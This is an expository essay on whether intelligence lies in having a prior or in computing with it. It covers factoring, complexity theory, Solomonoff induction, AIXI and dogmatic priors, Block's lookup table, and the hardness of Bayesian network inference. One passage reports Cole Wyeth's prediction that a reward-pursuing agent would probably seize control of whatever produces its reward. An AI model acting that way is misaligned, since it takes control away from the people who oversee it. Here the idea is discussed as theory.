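# Having a prior and carrying out inference: what intelligence requires of a bounded agent

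## What a prior is, what inference is, and why the difference matters

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs using evidence, with degrees of belief treated as probabilities. A reasoner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses before taking the evidence into account. Each hypothesis also has a likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed evidence. Conditioning on the evidence combines the prior with these likelihoods to produce the posterior, an updated distribution over the hypotheses. If the reasoner also has a utility function, a numerical measure of how much it wants each outcome, it can choose the action with the highest expected utility under the posterior. The prior, conditioning and the utility function together make up the ideal Bayesian agent of decision theory.

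Bayes' rule gives the posterior for a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior and P(E | H) is the likelihood. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

"Inference" here means the computation that turns a prior, a likelihood and evidence into a posterior, a prediction or a choice. Bayes' rule defines the correct posterior but doesn't specify how much computation is needed to find it. A post from the CyberCat Institute, a mathematical research group, states the rule and then calls computing posteriors in practice "very hard and very well studied". A bounded agent constantly faces this difficulty because its time, memory and energy are finite, whereas an ideal agent has no limit on computation.

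### Two primes and their product

Suppose someone draws two two-digit primes at random, multiplies them and shows only the product, 8,051. Which primes were they? The whole set-up fits in two lines:

```
Draw p and q independently and uniformly from the 21 primes between 10 and 99.
Show p × q.
```

The first line is the prior. The two lines together are a sampler, a program that generates evidence from a hypothesis and random bits without listing the probabilities of what it generates.

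Order does not matter and the same prime can come up twice, so there are 231 possible pairs. Each of the 210 pairs of different primes has a prior probability of 2/441, and each of the 21 pairs that repeat a prime has 1/441. The likelihood is 1 for a pair that multiplies to 8,051 and 0 for any other. A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, so only the pair 83 and 97 has a likelihood of 1. Its posterior probability is (1 × 2/441) / (2/441) = 1.

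Bayes' rule guarantees that some pair gets all the probability. To learn which pair, someone has to factor 8,051, which is easy for a number this small. One can list all 231 products and look for a match, or divide 8,051 by 11, 13, 17 and so on, reaching 83 on the nineteenth try. A quicker reasoner might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 minus 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). People using these methods have the same prior, likelihood and posterior, and differ only in how much work they do.

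Longer primes form far more pairs. Three-digit primes form 10,296 pairs and four-digit primes 563,391. Primes of a thousand bits have about 300 digits, and there are nearly 10²⁹⁸ of them, which makes roughly 3 × 10⁵⁹⁵ pairs, too many for anyone ever to list. The sampler needs only a new range in its first line, and an ordinary laptop can still find two random primes of that size and multiply them in moments.

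Good factoring methods are far faster than listing, so the size of the list alone does not put the answer out of reach. The public record is 896 bits. In *RSA-896* (2026), Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reports factoring a challenge number of that length on 19 September 2026 with the company's model Claude. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such records, the run took about thirty GPU-years, where a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor. The site estimates that a 2,048-bit number, slightly longer than the product of two thousand-bit primes, would take some 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much, or about a trillion GPU-years. This extrapolation is good to an order of magnitude at best. Rumours of a much faster algorithm circulated in November 2026, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public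 confirmation. Nobody can compute the posterior for thousand-bit primes with published methods and existing machines, but no proof rules out a better method, and a large enough quantum computer could compute it.

### Three ways to possess a prior

Saying that an agent "has" the prior over pairs of primes could mean that it holds a table or a sampler, or that it behaves in a certain way.

A table of probabilities for pairs of two-digit primes has 231 rows. The agent can apply Bayes' rule row by row, so the work grows with the number of rows. With a formula that gives the probability of any pair on request, the agent wouldn't need to write out the table, but it would still have to find out which pair to ask about. The CyberCat Institute describes both this kind of representation, which gives exact probabilities, and the alternative, a function that calls a random number generator and returns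 samples. Samplers are much easier to chain in practice, because the output of one can be fed into the next. Chaining exact probabilities requires summing over everything that might have happened in between.

Running a sampler backwards is harder. The simplest way to get a posterior from one is to run it repeatedly and keep only the runs that produce 8,051. About one run in 220 does. With thousand-bit primes, the share of matching runs falls to one in 3 × 10⁵⁹⁵. Each run has probability P(E) of matching the evidence, so less probable evidence takes more runs. An agent can therefore know how its evidence is produced and still be unable to reason back from it. Even so, some philosophers think samplers are the more promising account of what a mind contains. Thomas Icard, in *The Algorithmic Mind* (2014), proposes to ground subjective probability in a propensity to produce samples.

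The behavioural reading goes back to Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, who read an agent's probabilities off its choices. On this view an agent has the prior if it bets as though it had, even if nothing inside it looks like a distribution. Before the agent sees the product, this is an easy condition to meet. It should want odds of roughly ten to one before betting that 83 is among the primes. Once it has seen 8,051, it should bet on 83 at any odds. It can do that reliably only if it factors the number, or if somebody factored it earlier and built in the result. So if having the prior includes betting correctly after the evidence as well as before it, it already includes the inference. If having the prior means only having a table or a sampler, all of the inference remains to be done. Arguments about whether a prior is "enough" for intelligence often switch between these meanings, which changes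 the conclusion.

*Some issues with Bayesian epistemology*, an essay by someone who uses Bayesian methods in their work, ends with a more radical suggestion, that a feasible theory of decision may not need beliefs at all. An agent might just have actions, most of which would not correspond to any statement that could be true or false.

### Polynomial time, NP and counting

Describing how hard inference is in general requires a few terms from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Problems with such algorithms are considered tractable. Schoolbook multiplication runs in polynomial time, since doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Listing pairs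 of primes takes far longer than polynomial time, because each extra digit made the list about fifty times longer.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Recht (2026) explains in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer efficiently. Factoring is an example, since finding the factors 83 and 97 of 8,051 takes some effort, but checking them takes one multiplication. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a harder example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone could check a list of 300 names against the site's records, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group. Tens of thousands of problems, called NP-complete, are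 equivalent to this one because a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

Whether P equals NP is unresolved. Most specialists think they differ, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the chance at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). But a proof that they differ would have fewer implications for everyday reasoning than people tend to assume, because it would show only that no algorithm is fast on every case of an NP-complete problem. As Fortnow points out, existing programs could still work perfectly well on the cases anyone cares about.

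A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has already been disproved. It concerns the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any of the 2ⁿ settings of n true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. The hypothesis held that even a restricted version of the problem, with at most three variables in each clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic and OpenAI both published disproofs in October 2026, as Cook (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The disproofs have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer. But they do affect a theoretical claim about conditioning. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* observes that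 conditioning is NP-complete for many distributions and infers that it can take exponential time. The NP-completeness result still stands, but the usual reason for inferring exponential time from it no longer holds. It is safer to say that such updates take more than polynomial time, as far as anyone knows.

Solving a counting problem means finding how many solutions exist. This is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. Computing P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule, can require solving a counting problem. Suppose all 2ⁿ settings of a formula's n true-or-false variables have the same prior probability, and the evidence E is that the formula is true. Then P(E) is the number of settings that satisfy the formula, divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it means counting those settings.

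The factoring example does not have this difficulty. Once the reasoner knows that the product came from two different primes, P(E) is 2/441, with nothing left to add up. The only hard part is finding the pair. Inference can be hard because of a search or because of a sum, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other. Factoring, which Recht calls "one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory", is also a less extreme case than Fortnow's groups of friends. Nobody has shown it to be NP-complete, and a proof that P and NP differ would not show that factoring is hard.

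### The two questions in dispute

Does intelligence consist in having the right prior, or in the computing that an agent does with it?

In some cases, the prior explains why one agent predicts better than another. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in a row. A person who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely now gives heads a probability of 4/5 on the next toss. Another, whose prior was as firm as if they had already seen about a hundred heads and a hundred tails, gives it 103/203, barely more than half. Both calculations are easy, so if one of them forecasts better, the reason is the prior. The most ambitious versions of this idea are Ray Solomonoff's universal prior over all computable hypotheses and AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter built on it.

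Cases like 8,051 point the other way, since everyone who understands the game has the same prior but only some people find the factors. Alan Turing made a similar point about logic in 1950, in a passage Icard quotes. At each stage of a proof the rules permit many steps, and the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both obey the rules. Icard separates the questions of what follows from what, how a physical mechanism could work it out, and why an agent should draw one conclusion rather than any of countless others. Bayes' rule addresses the first. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* makes the computational objection most forcefully, arguing that reasoning uses real resources, so a standard that ignores them demands things no physical agent can do. A defender of the prior can reply that factoring 8,051 is clever only if the number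 really is a product of two hidden primes. If it were the price of a car, the effort would be wasted, and telling the two situations apart takes something like a prior.

The other question is whether designers can build the world model, meaning the representation of how the world produces observations, separately from the procedure that draws inferences from it. Factoring suggests they can. The two-line sampler has needed no revision while factoring methods have improved, and *Is RSA broken?* describes the records of 2026 as "faster engineering, not a math break". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Edward Hu have proposed building AI systems with this kind of separation. But factoring is a favorable case for their proposal because the world model is fully known from the start, whereas most agents have to learn theirs while using it.

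The CyberCat Institute post gives a reason to think this matters. Its author and the mathematician Toby Smithe study models made of several stages, each with its own approximate procedure for inferring input from output. They conjecture that if the model stays fixed, the approximations for all the stages can be trained at the same time and still converge on the correct posterior. If the system learns the model and the inference together, they expect that guarantee to fail, so the system could settle on false beliefs even in a world that never changes. They have proved neither conjecture; their convergence proof covers only a fixed model whose stages are trained one after another, starting from the stage nearest the evidence.

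## Ideal agents and lookup tables: intelligence defined by the right answers

If intelligence lay entirely in having the right prior, the most intelligent agent would be one whose prior included every hypothesis. Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, was an attempt to define such a prior. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the evidence. Solomonoff induction uses this prior to make predictions, and AIXI uses a similar one to choose actions. Their definitions specify exactly which answers are right but leave out the work of finding them. A lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input history, can also give right answers without working anything out. Philosophers have used such tables to argue that giving right answers is not enough for intelligence.

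### Solomonoff's sum over programs

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a coin. Most random programs do nothing of interest, but some print a string of symbols. Solomonoff's prior M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output will begin with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

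A program is minimal if cutting any bits from its end would stop it from printing x. Coin tosses produce a particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this weighting as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for simple ones.

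The predictor then conditions on the observed symbols. Each program either prints them or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0, as it was for the pairs of primes, and programs with likelihood 0 are eliminated. Infinitely many programs always remain, but suppose there were only two, one of 10 bits that prints 0 next and one of 13 bits that prints 1. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the predictor would give 0 a probability of 8/9.

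The main theorem limits the predictor's total error. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of the true sequence, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave the correct next symbol. The sum of these errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most K ln 2, or about 693 if the shortest program is 1,000 bits long.

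The proof starts from the fact that the true program contributes at least 2⁻ᴷ to M(x), however long x becomes. M(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the successive symbols of x. So this product is at least 2⁻ᴷ, and the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities sum to at most K ln 2. Each shortfall is at most the corresponding negative logarithm, so the shortfalls also sum to at most K ln 2.

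Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random processes in 1978, using squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities instead of the shortfalls. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, regards this bound as the main reason to trust the method when a sequence is long but a short program can generate it. Experience can also shrink the remaining error. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one picture whose complexity is about a million bits. The bound on total error is very large at first, but after the picture has appeared once, very little error remains, because "repeat what you just saw" is a short program.

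These theorems count errors but not steps of computation, and no program can calculate M. A program that has run for a million years without printing x might print it a minute later, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Someone could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x. The total would climb towards M(x), but nobody would know how much was still missing. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the problem of an unknown environment as solved for prediction, which is true only in the sense that the right answer has been defined.

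A predictor that is close to the ideal does not necessarily keep its guarantees either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies predictors that differ from the ideal by a small average amount η. However small η is, there are infinitely many environments in which the total squared error can grow in proportion to η × 2ᴷ, whereas the exact predictor's bound grows only in proportion to K. The construction makes predictions worse after histories to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability. This barely affects the average, but in one environment those histories are certain to occur.

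### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI extends this scheme to an agent that acts. At each step t it takes an action a and receives a percept e, made up of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. Write ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) for the total weight of the programs that would print those percepts in response to those actions. An AIXI with a lifetime of m steps follows this rule:

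```
At step t, choose the action a_t that maximises

sum over e_t, max over a_t+1, sum over e_t+1, ..., max over a_m, sum over e_m
    of (r_t + ... + r_m) × ξ(e_1...e_m | a_1...a_m)
```

The agent considers every possible future, weights the rewards in each by its probability, and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, looking only 20 steps ahead means comparing about 10¹² futures. The value of ξ for each future also depends on infinitely many programs.

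AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on it, even if nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI with an infinite horizon, under Hutter's original definition, is not. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Either will do, but confirming the tie may take forever. The other is that the original definition of value assumes the environment never ends, and no program can determine whether that is true.

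An agent can avoid the first obstacle by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and the second by using a different definition of value. The resulting agent is limit computable, though still not computable. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. Hutter has also defined a version of AIXI with a time limit.

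The same paper also notes that an agent with a fixed lifetime can meet only finitely many histories, so its best policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table. For at least some choices of universal machine, though, no single program can compute the table for every lifetime it is given as input.

### What depends on the choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so there are many universal priors. The choice among them matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other by using a translating program, so switching machines changes the error bound only by a constant that depends on the translator's length.

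Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such protection. Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built from any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ while the agent follows this policy, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture weight ε/2.

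With ε = 0.1, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 10/11. Deviating can yield at most 1, and only if the other hypothesis is true, which has probability 1/11, so its expected value is at most 0.091. As long as doing nothing has an expected value above 0.1, it is the only optimal action. While the agent does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 10/11 and 1/11.

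The same construction can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. (An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because the threat of later punishment can't deter it.) Another construction, the indifference prior, applies to agents with a finite lifetime. The first bits of every program scramble the agent's actions, so under this prior no action affects any reward the agent cares about, and every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops the time-limited AIXI from acting at all.

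These results also undermine a well-known measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter scored an agent by its average reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same machine. But Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior. AIXI is still Pareto optimal on every machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. But every policy has this property, because for each policy there is some environment that gives it more reward than its rivals.

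A defender who objects that nobody would choose such a perverse machine needs a way to tell which machines are natural. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a perverse machine to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware, and suggest calling a machine natural if a short translator for it exists on an agreed reference machine. This only moves the choice to the reference machine, and there is no agreed one. The test may not exclude the worst cases either. By Leike and Hutter's figures, translating to the dogmatic machine takes about as many extra bits as describing the policy and ε, and translating back takes only four bits when ε is 0.1. A simple policy like doing nothing takes few bits to describe, so requiring short translators would do little to rule out a dogmatic machine built around it.

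Extra exploration is a more promising remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that tries everything will also try actions it has good reason to think are disastrous.

The dogmatic agent is a serious problem for the view that intelligence is inference alone. It conditions and plans perfectly, with no limit on computation, yet it can do about as badly as an agent trying to fail. This can happen even when its predictions are correct. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but AIXI may never learn what the actions it avoids would have led to.

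### Reasons to study an agent nobody can build

The usual defence of these ideals is that a standard can be useful even if nothing meets it. Rathmanner and Hutter point to chess, where searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play. Nobody can carry out that search, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched smaller trees of moves and estimated the value of the positions it reached. They also mention quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all of chemistry, although chemists generally have to use approximations.

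A reader commenting on *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, compares Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, an idealised engine that converts the largest possible share of heat into work. The reader says that writing the Carnot engine's equations on a car's engine casing won't improve the car's mileage, but a good engine designer should know them, and a good AI designer should likewise know about Solomonoff induction.

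I think the comparison is a good one, but it also shows the limits of Solomonoff induction as a standard. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures and see how far a real engine falls short, whereas nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. A Carnot engine also reaches its full efficiency only by running infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. Engineers who need power have to give up some efficiency, and they need a theory that includes time to decide how much. An agent with a deadline similarly needs a theory that includes time to decide how much accuracy to give up.

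Another reader of Ngo's essay replies that scientists reason from limits constantly. Thermodynamics treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and computer scientists judge algorithms by how they behave on ever larger inputs. This usually works, but whether a limit is informative has to be checked in each case. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest in the limit are impractical at any size people use.

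In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth separates two uses of mathematical theories of idealised agents. Some researchers want an algorithm they could eventually run, while Wyeth mostly wants a model for predicting how very capable agents would behave. AIXI, which is uncertain about the world but has no computational limits, seems to Wyeth a roughly suitable model of an agent much smarter than anything it deals with. One conclusion is that an agent pursuing a reward signal would probably seize control of whatever produces the reward. Wyeth is fairly comfortable using models like this to predict that a safety plan will fail. Predicting success is harder, because it requires knowing that the model still holds as intelligence increases.

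A reply in the comments turns this distinction into a scale with four steps:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm their AI runs.
2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical, and run something conceptually close to it.
3. They run a system that the ideal merely inspired, with heuristics doing much of the work. The example is DQN, which replaces the table of action values in an older method, Q-learning, with a neural network.
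4. They study something like AIXI, which bears little resemblance to the system they run, and hope that the two share some properties.

The respondent adds that the strength of the evidence for the theorems and the plausibility of their assumptions also matter, and wants to be as close to the first step as possible for safety. Wyeth answers that anything better than the third or fourth step is unrealistic.

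We can use AIXI to study what follows when an agent pursues a reward with very good predictions, but not how an agent gets those predictions, because AIXI has them by assumption.

### Block's machine

Another awkward consequence of Legg and Hutter's measure is that a lookup table can score almost as high as AIXI, because the measure depends only on behaviour. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable policy can come as close as anyone likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first k actions in a lookup table and acting arbitrarily after that. If each reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a table covering the first 459 steps would come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) likewise characterises Solomonoff induction by demands on an agent's external behaviour.

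The philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to attack definitions of this sort in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Block's target was a refined version of the test, which defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block imagines programmers listing every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. If programmed properly, the machine would reply sensibly to anything. Yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. So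 whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block accepts that engineers could build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. His argument doesn't require machines to think as people do. Martians with quite different mental mechanisms could be intelligent, as long as those mechanisms were not like the lookup table.

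In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but finds the evidence for this in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing. If that's right, the example doesn't refute behavioural definitions of intelligence. However, the machine's lookup table is built to give sensible replies throughout an hour of typed conversation, so a behavioural difference would have to show up elsewhere, for example in how the machine copes with news that broke after the programmers finished. Block considers that case and answers that someone can be intelligent and ignorant of current events, as Robinson Crusoe was.

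The table would be far too large to store. Suppose an agent receives 100 inputs of 8 bits each, about as much as a short typed sentence. Each input has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁰⁰ = 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, possible sequences, and the table needs an entry for each. Entries for shorter histories add less than half a per cent. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so if each atom could hold one entry, the table would need the atoms of more than 10¹⁶⁰ universes. Each further input would multiply the table's size by 256.

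Block's own estimate for an hour of conversation is even larger. With 10¹⁵ possibilities for each of 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. A tree that stores one reply to each remark still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, even though only the judge's 50 sentences can vary.

### Ngo's comparison with the ideal Bayesian

Ngo's essay argues against strong Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality that should shape how people think about less capable agents. Ngo imagines a version of Block's table that lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. The table would behave like an ideal superintelligent agent for all that time, but studying it would be a poor way to learn about advanced AI, because "it's not doing anything remotely like thinking or reasoning".

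Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian has the same defect. To be sure of including the truth, it must consider every possible Turing machine, and to update on evidence it must work out how each corresponding universe develops. That amounts to "simulating every logically possible universe", which is a different kind of activity from thinking, though it happens to give the same answers in the limit.

The comparison is less exact than it looks, because the table does no inference when an input arrives, while Solomonoff induction is almost entirely inference, carried out by brute force on every hypothesis at once. One commenter objects that imagining future worlds certainly feels like thinking. But neither the table nor the ideal Bayesian has to decide what is worth working out, since the table has nothing left to calculate and the ideal Bayesian calculates everything. Turing's contrast between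 brilliant and footling reasoners was about this kind of choice. So Ngo's argument gives good reason to think that the ideal leaves out an important part of intelligence, but it doesn't establish that an ideal Bayesian isn't reasoning.

Ngo also doubts that the ideal helps people reason. In an invented dialogue, Alice tries to imitate an ideal Bayesian and Bob keeps stopping her. She proposes to ignore old evidence, since an ideal agent has already taken it into account. She wants to consider as many far-fetched hypotheses as possible and calculate her probabilities to more decimal places. She also sees no point in testing her ideas by making predictions, because an ideal agent gains nothing from announcing a prediction in advance. Each step brings her closer to the ideal in one respect but makes her a worse reasoner. To say which features she should copy, Bob needs common sense that the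 ideal doesn't supply.

A commenter's story about a large company's spelling and grammar checker suggests the opposite. The code was spread over many files, and nobody remembered that it was combining a prior with evidence. The commenter worked this out and noticed that two exponents differed for no good reason. Engineers had fitted the exponents to data, but their test data overlapped with their training data. Correcting this and making the exponents equal improved the program. The exponents were still not 1, the value that strict use of Bayes' rule would require. The theory helped find the mistake, but the engineers settled the final values in other ways.

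### Does the table's size rescue the behavioural definition?

Many critics have replied that nobody should draw conclusions from a table that can't exist. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes how this reply arose in the debate over John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding. Searle's critics said the example encouraged people to picture something as simple as a giant table. They argued that a compact and efficient program would have to contain representations of concepts and ways of learning and reasoning, because otherwise nobody could explain how it conversed with so few resources. Aaronson lists Stuart Shieber, Hector Levesque, Ian Parberry and Block among those who discussed the computational resources involved.

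Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but does not endorse it, because whether something has a mind would then depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. Aaronson's own argument is more modest. Even a conversation of 10²⁰ bits has finitely many possible histories, so a lookup table that passes the Turing test certainly exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks that no computer can pass must therefore argue that passing takes too many resources.

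Block has two answers to the appeal to size. First, if the definition is supposed to capture what "intelligence" means, a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. Second, if its defenders add that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion, they concede Block's point by adding a condition on what happens inside the system. That condition is also hard to state, because people may only put off the explosion long enough for practical purposes, and a sufficiently ingenious table might do that too.

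Block also describes a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body. The size objection doesn't apply to this machine, because it could run for a year on the same equipment as for an hour. Block thinks it would not be intelligent either. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce every step of the person's reasoning, while the table contains only the conclusions.

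Size works better as evidence than as a definition of intelligence. A program that fits in a computer cannot hold 2⁸⁰⁰ entries. If it responds well across the full range of possible histories, it must be working out most of its answers or using regularities that let a few stored facts cover many cases. Size therefore helps an observer tell inference from recall, but it doesn't show how much of each a compact system, such as a trained neural network, is doing.

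### Who did the inference?

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes a lookup table as a way to use memory to "reduce the computing or inferring to a minimum". That is true only once the table exists. If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Someone had to find a sensible reply for every history in the table, including those that would never come up. The inference therefore happens earlier, and there is far more of it. In the example with 100 inputs, an agent that thinks as it goes has to produce 100 responses, while the author of the table has to produce about 7 × 10²⁴⁰.

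This explains why the table seems stupid even though its answers are good. Block makes a similar point with a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but the player contributes nothing to them.

This explanation has a gap, because the table could in principle come about by accident, without anyone having thought of any of its replies. If each entry held a single random bit, the chance that every entry was right would be one in 2 to the power of 2⁸⁰⁰. Such a table would contain right answers that no one had inferred, but its owner would have no reason to trust it without checking the entries, and checking whether a reply is sensible also takes inference. So right answers can exist without inference, but an agent ordinarily needs inference to get them or to know that it has them.

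### A large but finite computer

Solomonoff induction may not be the best method to run on a computer with a finite speed, even if you can choose that speed to be as high as you like. Its defenders often say that it would beat any other method on an infinitely fast computer. At a finite speed, though, you might do better with sampling methods that concentrate on probable hypotheses, or by simulating only the parts of the world that affect what you'll see next. You would also have to divide the available time between these methods. With unlimited time they might all converge on the same predictions as Solomonoff's, but at any given speed some will be much better than others, just as a good factoring algorithm beats listing every pair of primes. These ways of saving computation also look more like intelligence than running every program does.

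The objection no longer holds for a large enough computer. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a machine with a googolplex of steps, 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, could try every program up to about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits long. The laws of physics as currently written would easily fit within that length, and clever shortcuts would make little practical difference. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year. Even at one operation per program, it would reach programs of only about 80 bits, the length of ten typed characters, and doubling its speed would add one bit.

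## Why computing a posterior is hard, exactly and approximately

Nobody can use Solomonoff's prior exactly, because it covers every program, but inference can be hard with much smaller priors too. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, a common way of writing down a prior over many variables. This means that a fast method for exact inference in these networks would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Later results cover approximate answers, and agents that need only a reasonably good choice rather than a probability.

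### A formula turned into a network

In a Bayesian network, each variable depends directly on a few others, called its parents, and has a table of its probabilities for every combination of their values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the prior probability of any set of values for all the variables. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) measures a network's size by the total size of its tables, so a fast method is one whose running time is polynomial in that total.

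Cooper's proof rests on the fact that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Take this formula:

```
(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3)
```

Course notes from the University of Illinois show how to convert such a formula. The three variables become nodes without parents, and here each is true with probability 1/2. Each bracket becomes a node that is true exactly when the bracket is true. Another node is true when the first two brackets are, and the output node is true when that node and the third bracket both are. This network has 23 rows of probabilities in total. A single output node with every bracket as a parent would also work, but its table would double in size with each extra bracket.

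The coins have eight equally likely settings. The formula is true in only two of them, one where only x2 is true and one where x1 and x3 are true and x2 is false. So the output node is true with probability 2/8, and since this is more than zero, the formula can be satisfied. The same test works for any formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets of three variables each turns into a network whose probability tables have 4,896 rows in total. That fits easily on a phone, though the coins have about 10³⁰ settings. A method that quickly computed the output probability of every such network would quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and with it every problem in NP.

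Multiplying the exact probability by the number of settings also gives the number of solutions, here 2/8 × 8 = 2. Exact inference is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, as the earlier calculation of P(E) suggested.

Conditioning can also make independent variables dependent, so a prior with a short description can have a posterior without an obvious one. Before we see the output, the three coins are independent, and three numbers describe them completely. Once we know the output is true, x1 and x3 always agree and x2 always differs from both. Each coin still has a probability of 1/2, but those three numbers are no longer enough to describe the distribution.

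### Approximate probabilities

An agent might be happy with a rough answer. Huggins gives two definitions of an approximation V to a conditional probability p, with ε as the permitted error:

```
absolute:  p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε
relative:  p/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε)
```

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that finding either kind of approximation is NP-hard. Huggins explains that if a randomised algorithm could find one with high probability in polynomial time, all of NP would be inside RP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Most complexity theorists think that NP is not contained in RP.

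If p is 2/8 and ε is 1, any answer from 1/8 to 1/2 is within the allowed relative error. The requirement is demanding because when p is 0, the only acceptable answer is 0. A relative approximation, however loose, therefore shows whether a formula has a solution.

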